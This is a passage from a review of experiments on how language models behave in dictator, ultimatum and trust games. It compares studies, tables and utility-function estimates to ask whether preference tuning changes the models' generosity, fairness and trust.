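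Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, found much larger differences between models. They tested ten open-weight models and described the game in three ways. The model advised "Player A" on what to offer, divided the money with the user, or played as Player A itself. The table gives the approximate share offered by eight of the models, calculated from the paper's regression estimates for answers without a written justification.

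| Model | Advises Player A | Divides with the user | Plays as Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |

The other two were reasoning versions of Phi 4, which offered less than Phi 4 when they advised Player A. Cook and colleagues call Phi 4 a base model only because Microsoft built the reasoning versions from it. Phi 4 had already been tuned to follow instructions, so this result doesn't compare tuned models with an untuned one.

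The differences between the columns help show how far helpfulness explains the offers. A good adviser to Player A recommends keeping the money, and four of the models that could be generous in another role recommended offering almost nothing. Those four offered more when the user was the recipient, as expected if training had taught them to serve the user. But the two Mistral Small models offered the most to a Player B who was not the user, so serving the user can't be the whole explanation, even for these models.

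Under the rules, Player B could reject the offer, but Player A would then keep the whole pot. Some models seem to have missed that a rejection would not hurt Player A. Phi 4 justified a 40% offer by noting that offers of 40 to 50% "are commonly accepted", which is a reason to offer 40% in the ultimatum game. Gemma 3 wrote "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing", although it would have kept everything if Player B had rejected the offer. These explanations may not reveal what produced the offers, but they suggest that some offers were made as if the game were the ultimatum game.

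Cook and colleagues also ran a "pie game", in which the other player chooses which of the two portions to take. Even a purely selfish player should then divide equally, and Gemma 3 offered about half. It was therefore responding to the rules when it offered zero in the dictator game, rather than answering 0 regardless of the game. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 offered about half in both games, so we can't tell from these results whether they were concerned with equality or simply divide any amount by two.

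All ten models had gone through post-training, yet their offers ranged from nothing to slightly over half, so post-training evidently does not guarantee sharing. OLMo 2's 51% offer does not show whether tuning made it more generous, because its base model could have offered 20%, half or 70%. The experiments do show that an equal split is a common answer among tuned models, and that the role a model plays can matter as much as which model it is.

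### How easily the gifts change

Telling a model what attitude to take can override its default almost completely. Phelps and Russell (2023), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, told three GPT models to play selfish, competitive, cooperative or altruistic characters. The selfish and competitive characters consistently gave nothing in the dictator game, and the cooperative and altruistic ones gave the most. The effects were about equally strong in all three models. Chan's game theorist had a similar effect on the largest instruct model, but an "altruistic" character made no significant difference to that model, possibly because its default answer was already close to what the altruistic character would give.

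These results show that the models can act as a selfish dictator would when told to be selfish, but not how much weight they give the other player's payoff without that instruction. A model that acts selfishly when told to is following instructions, as it was trained to do.

Describing a person has a less predictable effect than naming an attitude. Ma's 2024 study of dictator games gave models personas with demographic and personality traits. Einwiller and colleagues consider it the work closest to theirs, but note that it did not test whether its results were robust to different system prompts. Cook and colleagues drew 60 fictional people, such as a 54-year-old secretary with a competitive streak, from a dataset that mirrors the US population, and found that these personas had only a limited effect on allocations. A weak effect could be reasonable, since a secretary's age and job don't imply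 that she would give any particular amount.

Removing the social setting worked better. When Cook and colleagues disguised the division as, for example, a currency exchange, the models moved towards keeping the money. This suggests that the equal split depends on recognising a situation in which people normally share. A model could have learned to recognise such situations from pretraining text, preference tuning or both, so the result doesn't favour either source.

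### What the inferred utility functions mean

Cook and colleagues went on to estimate how strongly each model dislikes unequal payoffs. They used the Fehr–Schmidt formula with the two Greek letters swapped. In the notation used so far, where $\beta$ is the dislike of being ahead and $\alpha$ the dislike of being behind, a dictator who gives away a share $p$ of the pot has the utility

$$v(p) = (1-p) - \beta\,\max(1-2p,\,0) - \alpha\,\max(2p-1,\,0).$$

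A model's answers vary, so Cook and colleagues added random noise of size $\lambda$. This makes the probability of each gift proportional to $e^{v(p)/\lambda}$. They chose the values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ that made the observed gifts most probable.

Cook and colleagues report their results as logarithms. Converted back, $\beta$ is about 3.7 for OLMo 2, 2.3 for Mistral Small 3.2 and 1.5 for Phi 4. The human benchmark, from a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi, is about 0.42. Llama 4 Maverick is the only model below that, at 0.17, and Gemma 3 has no estimate because it always offered zero. Cook and colleagues conclude that most of the models are notably more averse to inequality than people are.

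Taken literally, the estimate of $\beta = 3.7$ implies that OLMo 2 should destroy its own money to avoid being ahead, even if the other player gets none of it. A player who is ahead and throws away a dollar loses 1 and narrows the gap by 1, which changes utility by $\beta - 1$, a gain of 2.7 here. The dictator game doesn't let players destroy money, so these offers can't confirm that prediction.

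The size of the estimates is also much less certain than it looks. The formula above implies that the probability of a gift, compared with that of an equal split, is

$$\log\frac{P(p)}{P(\tfrac12)} = \begin{cases} -\dfrac{2\beta-1}{\lambda}\left(\tfrac12-p\right) & \text{if } p<\tfrac12,\\[2ex] -\dfrac{1+2\alpha}{\lambda}\left(p-\tfrac12\right) & \text{if } p>\tfrac12. \end{cases}$$

The gifts determine only the two fractions, which measure how quickly gifts become rarer below and above half, so they can't identify all three unknowns. For example, a model with $\beta = 1.5$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.2$ makes every choice with the same probability as one with $\beta = 2.5$, $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, because both fractions equal 10 for each model.

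As the formula stands, offers that cluster around half can show that $\beta$ is above one half, the condition for preferring an equal split, but not whether it is 1.5 or 3.7. The estimates therefore support the claim that most of these models prefer equal splits, which was already visible in the raw offers, but they don't support a precise comparison with the strength of human preferences.

Cook and colleagues describe the models' preferences as consistent because the size of the pot made almost no difference. But they report one set of parameters per model, and a single $\beta$ can't describe Mistral Small 3.1 well, since it offered 44% when it played Player A and recommended 1% when it advised him.

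### Half, or more than half

Inequity aversion can explain an equal split but not a gift of more than half. Strong altruism could explain the larger gift, as it could explain why a few people give everything away.

Gifts above half are rarer than equal splits in the experiments on tuned models. Chan and colleagues found a trend towards the equal option, although a generous one was available. text-davinci-003 mostly gave between nothing and half. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 gave, on average, a few points above half in some of Cook's conditions, which is too little to mean much. The clearest cases of gifts above half are in the experiment by Einwiller and colleagues, where Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money, while Qwen more often kept the larger share.

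Some of these cases could be measurement errors. Einwiller's team had each model read its own free-text answer and record how much it had kept and given. A model that confused the two would record a 30% gift as a 70% gift, but would still record an equal split correctly. The team also found that long system prompts and larger amounts increased giving, so a model that gives away 70% in one condition may give half in another.

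Even a genuine gift of 70% or more needn't be altruistic. A model that places no value on its own payoff could give the money away without putting much weight on the other player's welfare. Einwiller and colleagues mention this indifference as a possible explanation. Johnson and Obradovich's task without a recipient is a good way to test it. In that task, text-davinci-003 took the most tokens available in 92% of decisions, so indifference to its own payoff probably doesn't explain its gifts. Einwiller and colleagues did not include such a task, so the large gifts from Grok, Gemini and Llama could reflect either altruism or indifference.

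## Do tuned models offer more and accept less in the ultimatum game?

In the ultimatum game, unlike the dictator game, the partner can refuse the offer, and that choice distinguishes altruism from fairness. Tuned models' offers range from almost nothing to nearly the whole sum, and most of these models readily accept small offers. Nobody knows whether tuning caused either behavior, because almost all the experiments tested only tuned models.

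### What a low acceptance threshold means

An altruistic responder accepts every positive offer, while an inequity-averse one rejects offers below a threshold that rises with $\alpha$. When two players divide $100, the threshold is $25 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and about $33 for $\alpha = 1$. A threshold of $s$ dollars implies $\alpha = s/(100 - 2s)$, so $\alpha$ is 0.125 for a responder with a threshold of $10 and 2 for one with a threshold of $40.

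A tuned model that accepts lower offers than its base model may be more altruistic and less insistent on fairness. It may also be more selfish, since a purely selfish responder accepts any positive offer. An offer of $0 helps distinguish the two, because an altruist accepts it so that the proposer gets the money, while a selfish responder has no reason to prefer either answer.

A responder who is offered $s$ dollars, more than half, has the utility $s - \beta\,(2s - 100)$, which stays positive for every offer if $\beta$ is below 1. With $\beta = 3.7$, the value that Cook and colleagues estimated for OLMo 2, the utility turns negative once the offer passes about $58. If that estimate were right, OLMo 2 would turn down $60 out of $100 and leave both players with nothing, which a single ultimatum game could test.

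### What tuned models offer

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six tuned models play both roles, with $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000 at stake. The model either played for itself or advised a user, and the opponent was either a person or another AI. Proposers stated how much to keep and give, and responders stated the smallest share they would accept. The table shows averages over all these conditions.

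| Model | Average offer | Average acceptance threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |

GPT-5 mini came closest to the selfish prediction, which Araujo and Uhlig call "Spock mode". In "human mode", a model offers close to an equal split, as people do. They also found an "altruistic mode", in which the proposer offers well over half. People's average offers are rarely that high; the highest in Oosterbeek's meta-analysis was 58%.

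Most models switched between these patterns. The larger Llama offered about 92% when it played for itself against another AI for $10, but recommended offering about 20% when it advised a user. DeepSeek's model offered 27 percentage points more to people than to AIs, whereas Gemma offered people 24 points less. The smaller Llama's offers fell by about 13 points with each tenfold increase in stakes, or roughly 40 points between $10 and $10,000. Human proposers in Oosterbeek's data changed their offers by less than six points over the whole range of stakes. GPT-5 mini's offers did not change with the stakes, and Gemma's rose with them.

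In the January 2026 version of *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig suggest that RLHF may make some models too polite, and that this likely explains the offers above half. They tested no base model, so this is a conjecture. In the abstract of the revised version (2026), they instead attribute the altruistic offers to the risk that the responder refuses. The models' written reasons support this. Mistral, for example, advised a user to keep $1 and give the other AI $9 to make a payoff above zero more likely.

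Fear of rejection is a good reason to offer half but not $90, because an even split already satisfies every inequity-averse responder and the extra $40 doesn't make them less likely to reject. If the models' written reasons explain their offers, the models badly misjudge the risk of rejection. The larger Llama would itself have accepted about 10% on average. But the reasons may have little to do with how the models chose their offers, and Araujo and Uhlig warn against relying on them too heavily.

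Some of the extreme offers could be misunderstandings. The question describes the whole $10 as money "to distribute" between the players, but the answer form uses "distribute" only for the other player's share. A model that entered $10 there and $0 as the amount to keep would look very generous by mistake. Araujo and Uhlig discarded answers whose two parts did not add up to the total, but that check would not have caught this error. Mistral's $9 offer shows that at least some of the generous answers were deliberate.

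Araujo and Uhlig also calculated how much of the attainable payoff each proposer gave up. They assumed that a human responder accepts offers of 25% or more and that an AI responder has the model's own average threshold. A proposer facing a threshold of $25 can keep at most $75, so offering $90 gives up $65 of that, or 87%. Offering $20 gives up all of it, because the responder refuses.

They interpret the large losses as a possible effect of alignment training, such as RLHF. But the measure includes losses from stingy mistakes as well as generous ones. When DeepSeek's model advised a user who faced another AI, the user lost 100% of the attainable payoff. By their regression estimates, the model recommended offering about 10%, although it would have demanded between 13 and 27% from a human proposer, depending on the stakes. The loss came from offering too little, so it does not suggest excessive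 politeness.

### Offers with and without a veto

An ultimatum offer reflects both generosity and caution about rejection, and comparing it with the same model's gift in the dictator game separates the two. Let $v(s)$ be the value a player places on a split that gives the other player $s$, with a rejection valued at zero, and let $p(s)$ be the chance that the responder accepts. A dictator chooses the gift $g$ that maximizes $v(s)$, while a proposer chooses the offer that maximizes $p(s)\,v(s)$.

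If larger offers are at least as likely to be accepted as smaller ones, a proposer never does best by offering less than $g$. The proposer values any such offer less than $g$, and it is no more likely to be accepted. A player with stable preferences therefore offers at least as much when the responder has a veto as when the responder has none.

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) made this comparison with ten tuned models in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*. They adapted a field experiment that Andersen and colleagues ran in Northeast India, with stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees, and added a stake of 200,000. They asked each model for 150 decisions in every condition. The table gives the average share across the five stakes, calculated from their results for each stake.

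| Model | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% |
| Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% |

These model names come from the text of Polachek and colleagues' paper, but their list of model identifiers has Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 instead of Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1.

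Only the first five models offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest case of strategy without generosity, since it gave almost nothing as a dictator and slightly more when the other player could refuse. Its visible reasoning was about how little it could safely offer. In one game for 20 rupees, that reasoning included the claim that people often reject offers below 20%, and the model offered 5 rupees. GPT-5.1 gave a third of the money even when the other player could not refuse, so generosity could account for most of its ultimatum offer.

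The other five models gave less in the ultimatum game, where the partner could reject the offer, than in the dictator game. No stable preference explains this if a model expects low offers to be rejected more often. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models fail to distinguish between the two games. Another possible explanation is the wording of the study's instructions. The ultimatum version includes a fairly long argument that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer, and that the proposer should therefore offer the minimum. The dictator version also recommends the minimum, but without the argument about the responder. GPT-4, which gave 49% in the dictator game and 22% in the ultimatum game, may have been following the longer argument for selfishness.

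A proposer convinced by that argument wouldn't worry about a veto and should make the same offer in both games. So a gap of zero between the two offers wouldn't prove that a model had misunderstood the rules.

The instructions also affect the comparison with people. Andersen's team used this wording to elicit low offers from human proposers, who gave 19% on average, compared with 40% in Oosterbeek's meta-analysis. A model that gives 35% looks generous compared with Andersen's proposers but slightly stingy compared with those in the meta-analysis.

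Every prompt also began by telling the model to answer as if it were human. When Polachek and colleagues repeated this instruction at the end of the ultimatum prompt, Kimi's offers rose by about 30 points, roughly as much as they had fallen from the dictator game to the ultimatum game. Opus's offers rose by 21 points, and Sonnet 4.5's fell by 7. Because repeating one sentence changed offers this much, the table is weak evidence of how generous any of these models is in general.

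### What tuned models refuse

As responders, most of the models that Araujo and Uhlig tested would accept less than people usually do. Four of the six had average thresholds below 17%, whereas human responders tend to regard 20 to 30% as the lowest fair offer. GPT-5 mini would accept almost any offer. Taken at face value, DeepSeek's threshold of 16.5% implies an $\alpha$ of about 0.25, and the larger Llama's threshold of 10% implies an $\alpha$ of about 0.12.

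Mistral's average threshold of 46.7% would imply an $\alpha$ of about 7, but random thresholds would have a similar average, about 50%. The reported standard error suggests that Mistral's answers had a standard deviation of about 17 points, compared with 29 for random picks, so they weren't purely random but varied too much to show a firm demand for an equal split.

The averages also combine answers that no single $\alpha$ can describe. In the formula, the threshold is the same share of the money whatever the stakes. But when the larger Llama played for itself against another AI, the regression estimates put its threshold at about 2% for $10 and 53% for $10,000. The smaller Llama's threshold was about 69% of $10 when a person made the offer, so it would have refused an even split, which an inequity-averse responder never does.

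*When Artificial Minds Negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2025) tested more responders but only one offer. In it, 17 open models decided whether to accept €8 out of €40 (20%). By the formula, an inequity-averse responder accepts this offer if $\alpha$ is below one third, so the experiment can show whether a model's $\alpha$ is above or below one third, but not the smallest offer it would accept.

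Most of the prompts assigned one of five personality levels, from cooperative to ruthless, based on a psychological scale of selfishness called the Dark Factor. Across all prompts, the models accepted 80.4% of offers, close to the 81.0% that human responders accepted in an earlier study. However, five models accepted every offer at every level, while a version of Llama 2 called "uncensored" accepted only 19.6%. The similar averages are therefore weak evidence that individual models behave like people.

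The personality levels illustrate the conflict between altruism and fairness. Models accepted least often, 69% of the time, when told to put "fairness and cooperation over personal gain". Acceptance rose to 92% at the middle level, which allowed some selfishness, and fell to 75% at the most ruthless level. Ferraz's team coded acceptance as the prosocial choice, so by their measure the friendliest personality was the least prosocial. If the models took the instruction as a reason to insist on fair treatment, refusing €8 makes sense. Ferraz and colleagues describe the corresponding human pattern in both directions, so it's unclear whether the models departed from it.

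The uncensored Llama is weak evidence of how a model behaves without preference tuning. Its name suggests that its makers trained it to refuse fewer requests, which is still post-training, and the sample did not include the ordinary chat version of Llama 2 for comparison. Its acceptance rate also changed by 27 points with the temperature setting, more than any other model's, so many of its rejections of offers may be due to noise.

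An older experiment shows why responders need to be tested on more than one offer. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) gave five OpenAI models a short scene in which, for example, Mr. Wagner offers Ms. Huang part of $10. The models then completed the sentence "Ms. Huang decides to". The researchers recorded the probabilities of "accept" and "reject" for every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10, across 10,000 pairs of names.

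The two smallest models predicted that the responder would accept almost any offer. The third predicted that she would nearly always refuse. The fourth predicted that 60% of responders would accept $0 and all of them would accept $10, but its predictions otherwise varied little with the amount. Only the fifth produced a human-like curve, with responders rarely accepting $0 or $1 and almost always accepting $5 or more.

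Three of the models Aher and colleagues tested did not respond to the size of the offer. If the study had used only a $2 offer, the smallest models would have seemed altruistic and the third strongly committed to fairness. In Chan's stories, too, larger models advised rejecting stingy offers more often than smaller ones did.

All the models that Aher's team name were tuned, so the improvement doesn't show what tuning adds. The fifth was apparently text-davinci-002, which OpenAI tuned without reinforcement learning. If so, a model could predict human-like refusals without RLHF. The task was also to predict what somebody else would do. The fifth model predicted that men would accept $2 from a woman 60% of the time and that women would accept it from a man only 20% of the time, which presumably reflects how it represents men and women rather than its own threshold for accepting an offer.

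### Is preference tuning responsible?

Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* that fine-tuning on human preferences may stop models from playing extreme characters convincingly. They ran 2,700 games in which two copies of a model divided $10. Each copy played a greedy, fair or selfless character, in some games after reasoning about its own or its opponent's beliefs and intentions. The models nearly always picked a strategy that suited their character, but the outcomes were less extreme than the team expected. Greedy proposers ended up with 60 to 64% of the money on average, rather than the predicted 70% or more.

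Yadav and colleagues tested six models, all of them post-trained, and had no untuned model for comparison. They acknowledge this in their October 2026 revision and say they cannot rule out other causes, including what the models learned in pretraining. The seven models that *Assessing Social Alignment* (2024) compares with human responders had also gone through post-training. Such experiments can show that tuned models accept too readily or bargain too softly, but not that RLHF caused this.

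The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation for the mild outcomes. A refusal didn't end the game until the fifth round, so a responder could refuse in the first four rounds and hope for a better offer. The expected 70% was for a greedy proposer's opening demand, whereas the 60 to 64% was the share after bargaining. Greedy responders were expected to hold out for at least 60%. Two players who insisted on these shares could never have agreed, yet about 94% of games between two greedy players ended in a deal. At least one player in those games must have given way, which even a thoroughly selfish player would do to avoid ending up with nothing.

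A proper test would present the same offers to the base, SFT and preference-tuned checkpoints of one lineage. The prompts in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) are a suitable starting point. They cover every whole-dollar offer from $1 to just under half and call for a one-word answer. Some include an instruction to maximize the model's payoff, which a test of fairness should leave out. The test should also add an offer of $0, to separate altruistic from selfish responders, and offers above half, to identify models that accept or refuse everything.

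From the acceptance rates, researchers could estimate two numbers for each checkpoint:

$$P(\text{accept } s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s-\theta)/\kappa}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's threshold, the offer it accepts half the time, and $\kappa$ measures how noisy its choices are. Suppose a base model has a threshold of $30 and a $\kappa$ of 20, and tuning lowers $\kappa$ to 5 without moving the threshold. Acceptance of a $20 offer then drops from 38% to 12%, while acceptance of a $40 offer rises from 62% to 88%. Tuning has only made the model more consistent, but a researcher who tested only the $20 offer would wrongly conclude that it had made the model stricter about fairness, and one who tested only the $40 offer would wrongly conclude the opposite.

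The method of asking responders which offers they would accept has to be the same at every stage of training. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* includes a prompt that asks directly for the minimum acceptable offer as a whole number. This is quicker than going through every offer, but people reject more when they state a threshold in advance. If a base model responded to each offer and its tuned successor stated a threshold, the effect of the different methods could be mistaken for an effect of tuning.

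The same checkpoints would also have to play the dictator game, because a lower acceptance threshold suggests altruism only if the model also gives more as dictator after tuning. If it gives less, the lower threshold suggests selfishness.

No published study seems to have compared the lowest offers that a base model and its tuned version will accept. Shapira and colleagues came close with their bargaining games, but they tested the models' predictions of what people would accept, not the models' own choices.

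## Do tuned models trust more and repay more?

Of the three games, researchers seem to have run only the trust game on matched base and tuned checkpoints. In that experiment, *Coopshift*, tuned models cooperated less than their base models on average over many rounds. But it used an unusual three-player version of the game, and some of the base models gave nearly the same answer whatever the rules were. Experiments with the ordinary two-player game have not compared matched checkpoints. The tuned models in them often send about half their money and differ widely in how much they return.

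### Separating trust from altruism

A sender may pass on money because some of it will probably come back, or because the other player will benefit. Suppose a sender with $10 passes on $x$ dollars, the experimenter triples them, and the sender expects the trustee to return a share $f$ of the tripled amount. The sender then expects to end up with

$$10 - x + 3fx = 10 + (3f-1)\,x.$$

A selfish sender therefore sends everything when expecting more than the break-even share of one third, and nothing when expecting less. For a sender who also puts weight $w$ on the trustee's payoff, each dollar sent changes utility by

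$$(3f-1) + 3w\,(1-f).$$

The threshold for $w$ is one third if the sender expects nothing back and falls to one ninth if the sender expects a quarter back. A transfer of $10 may therefore come from a selfish sender who expects 40% back or from an altruist who expects nothing.

A dictator game with the same multiplier separates the two motives. The other player still receives three times the amount sent but can't return any of it, and the sender knows this. Any extra amount sent in the trust game is then due to the prospect of repayment. The multiplier has to be the same because tripling makes giving cheaper. A sender with $w = 0.5$ gives nothing in the ordinary dictator game and everything in the tripled one, so if we compared the trust game with the ordinary game, this sender's altruism would look like trust.

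Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, compared the trust game with a tripled dictator game, in which the recipient cannot send money back. In the human experiment they used as a benchmark, people sent $6.0 out of $10 in the trust game and $3.6 in the dictator game. GPT-4 sent $6.9 and $6.3. The prospect of repayment therefore accounted for 40% of what people sent in the trust game but only 9% of what GPT-4 sent, and GPT-4's difference between the games was barely statistically significant. Llama 2 13B did not send more in the trust game.

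Most of GPT-4's apparent trust therefore looks like a willingness to give money away. Inequity aversion doesn't explain it well, since a dictator who gives $6.30 keeps $3.70 while the other player receives $18.90. If the other player starts with nothing, a gift of $2.50 would leave both with $7.50. GPT-4 may have been altruistic, or it may have chosen a generous-sounding amount without accounting for the tripling.

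### How much tuned models send

GPT-4's large transfers were not typical of the eleven models Xie and colleagues tested, which included several versions of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Vicuna. Each model played as 53 fictional people with names, jobs and backgrounds, and wrote out its beliefs, desires and intentions before naming an amount. Vicuna 7B sent the most and a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo sent the least. The human average, $5.97, fell between them. The amount sent also depended on the character. GPT-4 sent all $10 as someone who believed strongly in human goodness, and $5 as a cautious analyst.

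Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, left out such characters in their main condition. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they typed the rules into the public chat pages of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Both players started with 12 points. The sender could send 0, 4, 8 or 12, and the game tripled whatever was sent. In a single round, all three models sent about half on average, as did the 82 women in an earlier laboratory experiment. Random choices among the four amounts would also average half, but the models' answers varied only half as much as the women's, which is too little for random choices.

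When the researchers told the models to play as selfish or unselfish people, only Bard still matched the women. It sent 49% as a selfish player and 66% as an unselfish one, close to what women who had given little and a lot in a dictator game sent, respectively. ChatGPT-4 sent 23% and 73%, and Claude sent 20% and 87%. Across the whole experiment, the effect of such instructions on the amounts sent and returned was 2 to 2.5 times as large as the effect of switching models.

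Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025), in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, tested whether models learn whom to trust. The models played ten rounds as the sender, with $10 per round, against a program that always returned the same share of the tripled transfer. The prompt gave the number of rounds left and the average amounts sent and returned so far. It also described the model as a "helpful", "profit-maximizing" or "risk-seeking" assistant.

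Li's team reported profits as a fraction of the maximum, and the average transfer follows from those figures. When the program returns half, a sender who sends $x$ earns $10 + 0.5x$ per round, and the maximum is $15$. A sender who earns a fraction $p$ of the maximum must therefore have sent $30p - 20$ dollars on average. The table gives the results, which could be off by about 15 cents because the original figures were rounded.

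| Model | Helpful, half comes back | Helpful, nothing comes back | Profit-maximizing, half comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | $9.1 | $0.8 | $7.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70B) | $8.8 | $0.9 | $7.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | $4.9 | $3.6 | $4.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | $5.5 | $1.0 | $4.9 |
| o1-mini | $6.7 | $0.4 | $0 |
| o3-mini | $9.4 | $0.8 | $0 |

Once a sender has learned that nothing comes back, the game is in effect a dictator game with tripled transfers. In the helpful role, five of the six models sent such a receiver $1 or less per round, even counting the early rounds before they had learned this. An altruist with $w$ above one third would have kept sending. So the five models' large transfers to the reliable receiver look like sensible investments, unlike GPT-4's transfers in Xie's experiment. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the exception, but it may have been slow to adjust, since it sent the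 reliable receiver only $1.30 more than it sent the one that returned nothing.

Changing "helpful" to "profit-maximizing" cut o3-mini's average transfer from $9.40 to nothing. Its written reasoning treated the exchange as a single round in which the receiver would keep everything. Because it sent no money, it got no evidence that half would have been returned. DeepSeek-R1 sent the full $10, and one of its explanations derived the one-third threshold and cited the fact that people in experiments often return more than that. Both are reasoning models, so extra training in reasoning doesn't consistently raise or lower trust.

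### How much tuned models return

In the single-round game, Ou and colleagues found that all three chatbots repaid more than the women did. The women returned 17% of the points they held, compared with about 23% for Claude, 27% for Bard and 32% for ChatGPT-4.

These percentages include the receiver's own 12 points. If the sender passes on 8 points, the receiver holds 36, and the sender breaks even when 22% of that comes back. The sender loses about 2 points at the women's average of 17%, which returns about 6 points, and gains about 3.5 at ChatGPT-4's 32%, which returns about 11.5. As shares of the tripled transfer, the women's average would be about 26%, Claude's 35% and ChatGPT-4's 48%. The human average in Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis was 37%, so only ChatGPT-4 looks clearly more generous than people in general. These conversions are rough because the averages combine transfers of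 different sizes.

The differences changed when the same pair played six rounds. In the first round, ChatGPT-4 returned 51%, the women 34%, and Claude and Bard between 17 and 21%. When a receiver returned 10 percentage points more, human senders raised their next transfer by about 14 points. ChatGPT-4 and Bard hardly changed theirs, and Claude sent slightly less.

The procedure may explain part of this. Each chatbot played both sides, and in the single-round version it produced 30 games per request. The model was therefore repaying an amount it had just made up, with no separate player trusting it. Ou's team had also used worked examples earlier in the same conversation to correct the chatbots' misunderstandings of the rules.

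*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) tested how much 20 tuned models, including members of the GPT-5 family, expect others to return. Each model saw five past transactions and predicted what share the next trustee would return. A program generated five new transactions from that prediction, the model predicted again, and so on for 30 steps. Because the model never saw more than five transactions at a time, the influence of the starting values faded and its predictions settled around its default expectation.

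GPT-4.1's predictions were the closest to the human results, while GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted lower returns than people actually make. These predictions are about someone else's behavior, so they bear more on trust than on repayment. When GPT-4.1 played the trustee, its predictions matched its own repayments only slightly better than the human distribution did (a typical error of 0.119 compared with 0.127). Expectations also depend on a model's training data. *Social Priors* (2026) found that models sent more after training on prosocial descriptions of AI users than on antisocial ones.

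### Base and tuned models over many rounds

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had copies of seven open models play four games, including a trust game, for up to 500 rounds. They varied how many past rounds the players could see. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell when the players could see more rounds. In the trust game, Google's Gemma 3 12B cooperated 51.2% of the time when it saw two past rounds and 9.5% when it saw 80.

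When the researchers replaced the real history with an invented record of cooperation of the same length, much of the cooperation returned, so prompt length alone did not cause the fall. Leaving out the written reasoning often made the fall smaller. Fine-tuning Mistral 7B on reasoning about long-term benefits, taken from a public goods game, raised its cooperation by 15 to 79 percentage points in the four games. However, 98% of the training examples ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to reason about long-term benefits.

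In *Coopshift*, an overlapping team of Liu and colleagues looked for the training stage at which the memory curse appears. They tested seven lineages with between 1.7 and 8 billion weights, namely OLMo 3, SmolLM2, Zephyr, Tülu 3, InternLM2, DeepSeekMath and Nemotron-Cascade. After SFT, four were trained with DPO, two with RLHF, and DeepSeekMath with reinforcement learning on mathematics. DeepSeekMath's final checkpoint is therefore not strictly preference-tuned, but the averages below count it as such.

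There were six games besides the trust game:

- In the public goods game, players pay into a pot that the experimenter enlarges and shares out equally.
- In the common-pool game, they hold back from overusing a shared resource.
- In the donation game, each player can pay a cost to benefit the others.
- In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone benefits if at least one player bears a cost.
- In the assurance game, joining a project pays only if enough others join.
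- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim an amount, and the lower claim earns a bonus at the other player's expense.

The researchers used 84 payoff settings. Each checkpoint made single decisions with no history and also played 200 rounds against copies of itself, seeing either the last 2 or the last 40 rounds. The prompt for the repeated games included a 99% chance of another round and an instruction to maximize long-run points.

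The table shows average cooperation, in percent, when 40 rounds were visible. The first number is for the payoffs that most favored cooperation, and the second is for those that least favored it. For the traveler's dilemma, the numbers are average claims on a scale from 0 (lowest) to 100 (highest).

| Game | Base | SFT | Preference-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 60 → 57 | 43 → 34 | 42 → 31 |
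| Common pool | 68 → 66 | 31 → 27 | 24 → 20 |
| Donation | 54 → 54 | 16 → 13 | 12 → 9 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 81 → 70 | 52 → 42 | 46 → 34 |
| Assurance | 87 → 87 | 81 → 75 | 85 → 76 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 40 → 38 | 67 → 67 | 63 → 60 |

The tuned models cooperated less than the base models in the first five games and in the trust game. They also earned fewer points on average in the public goods and donation games. But they made higher claims in the traveler's dilemma, where both players do better if both claim high than if both claim low, so tuning didn't reduce cooperation in every game.

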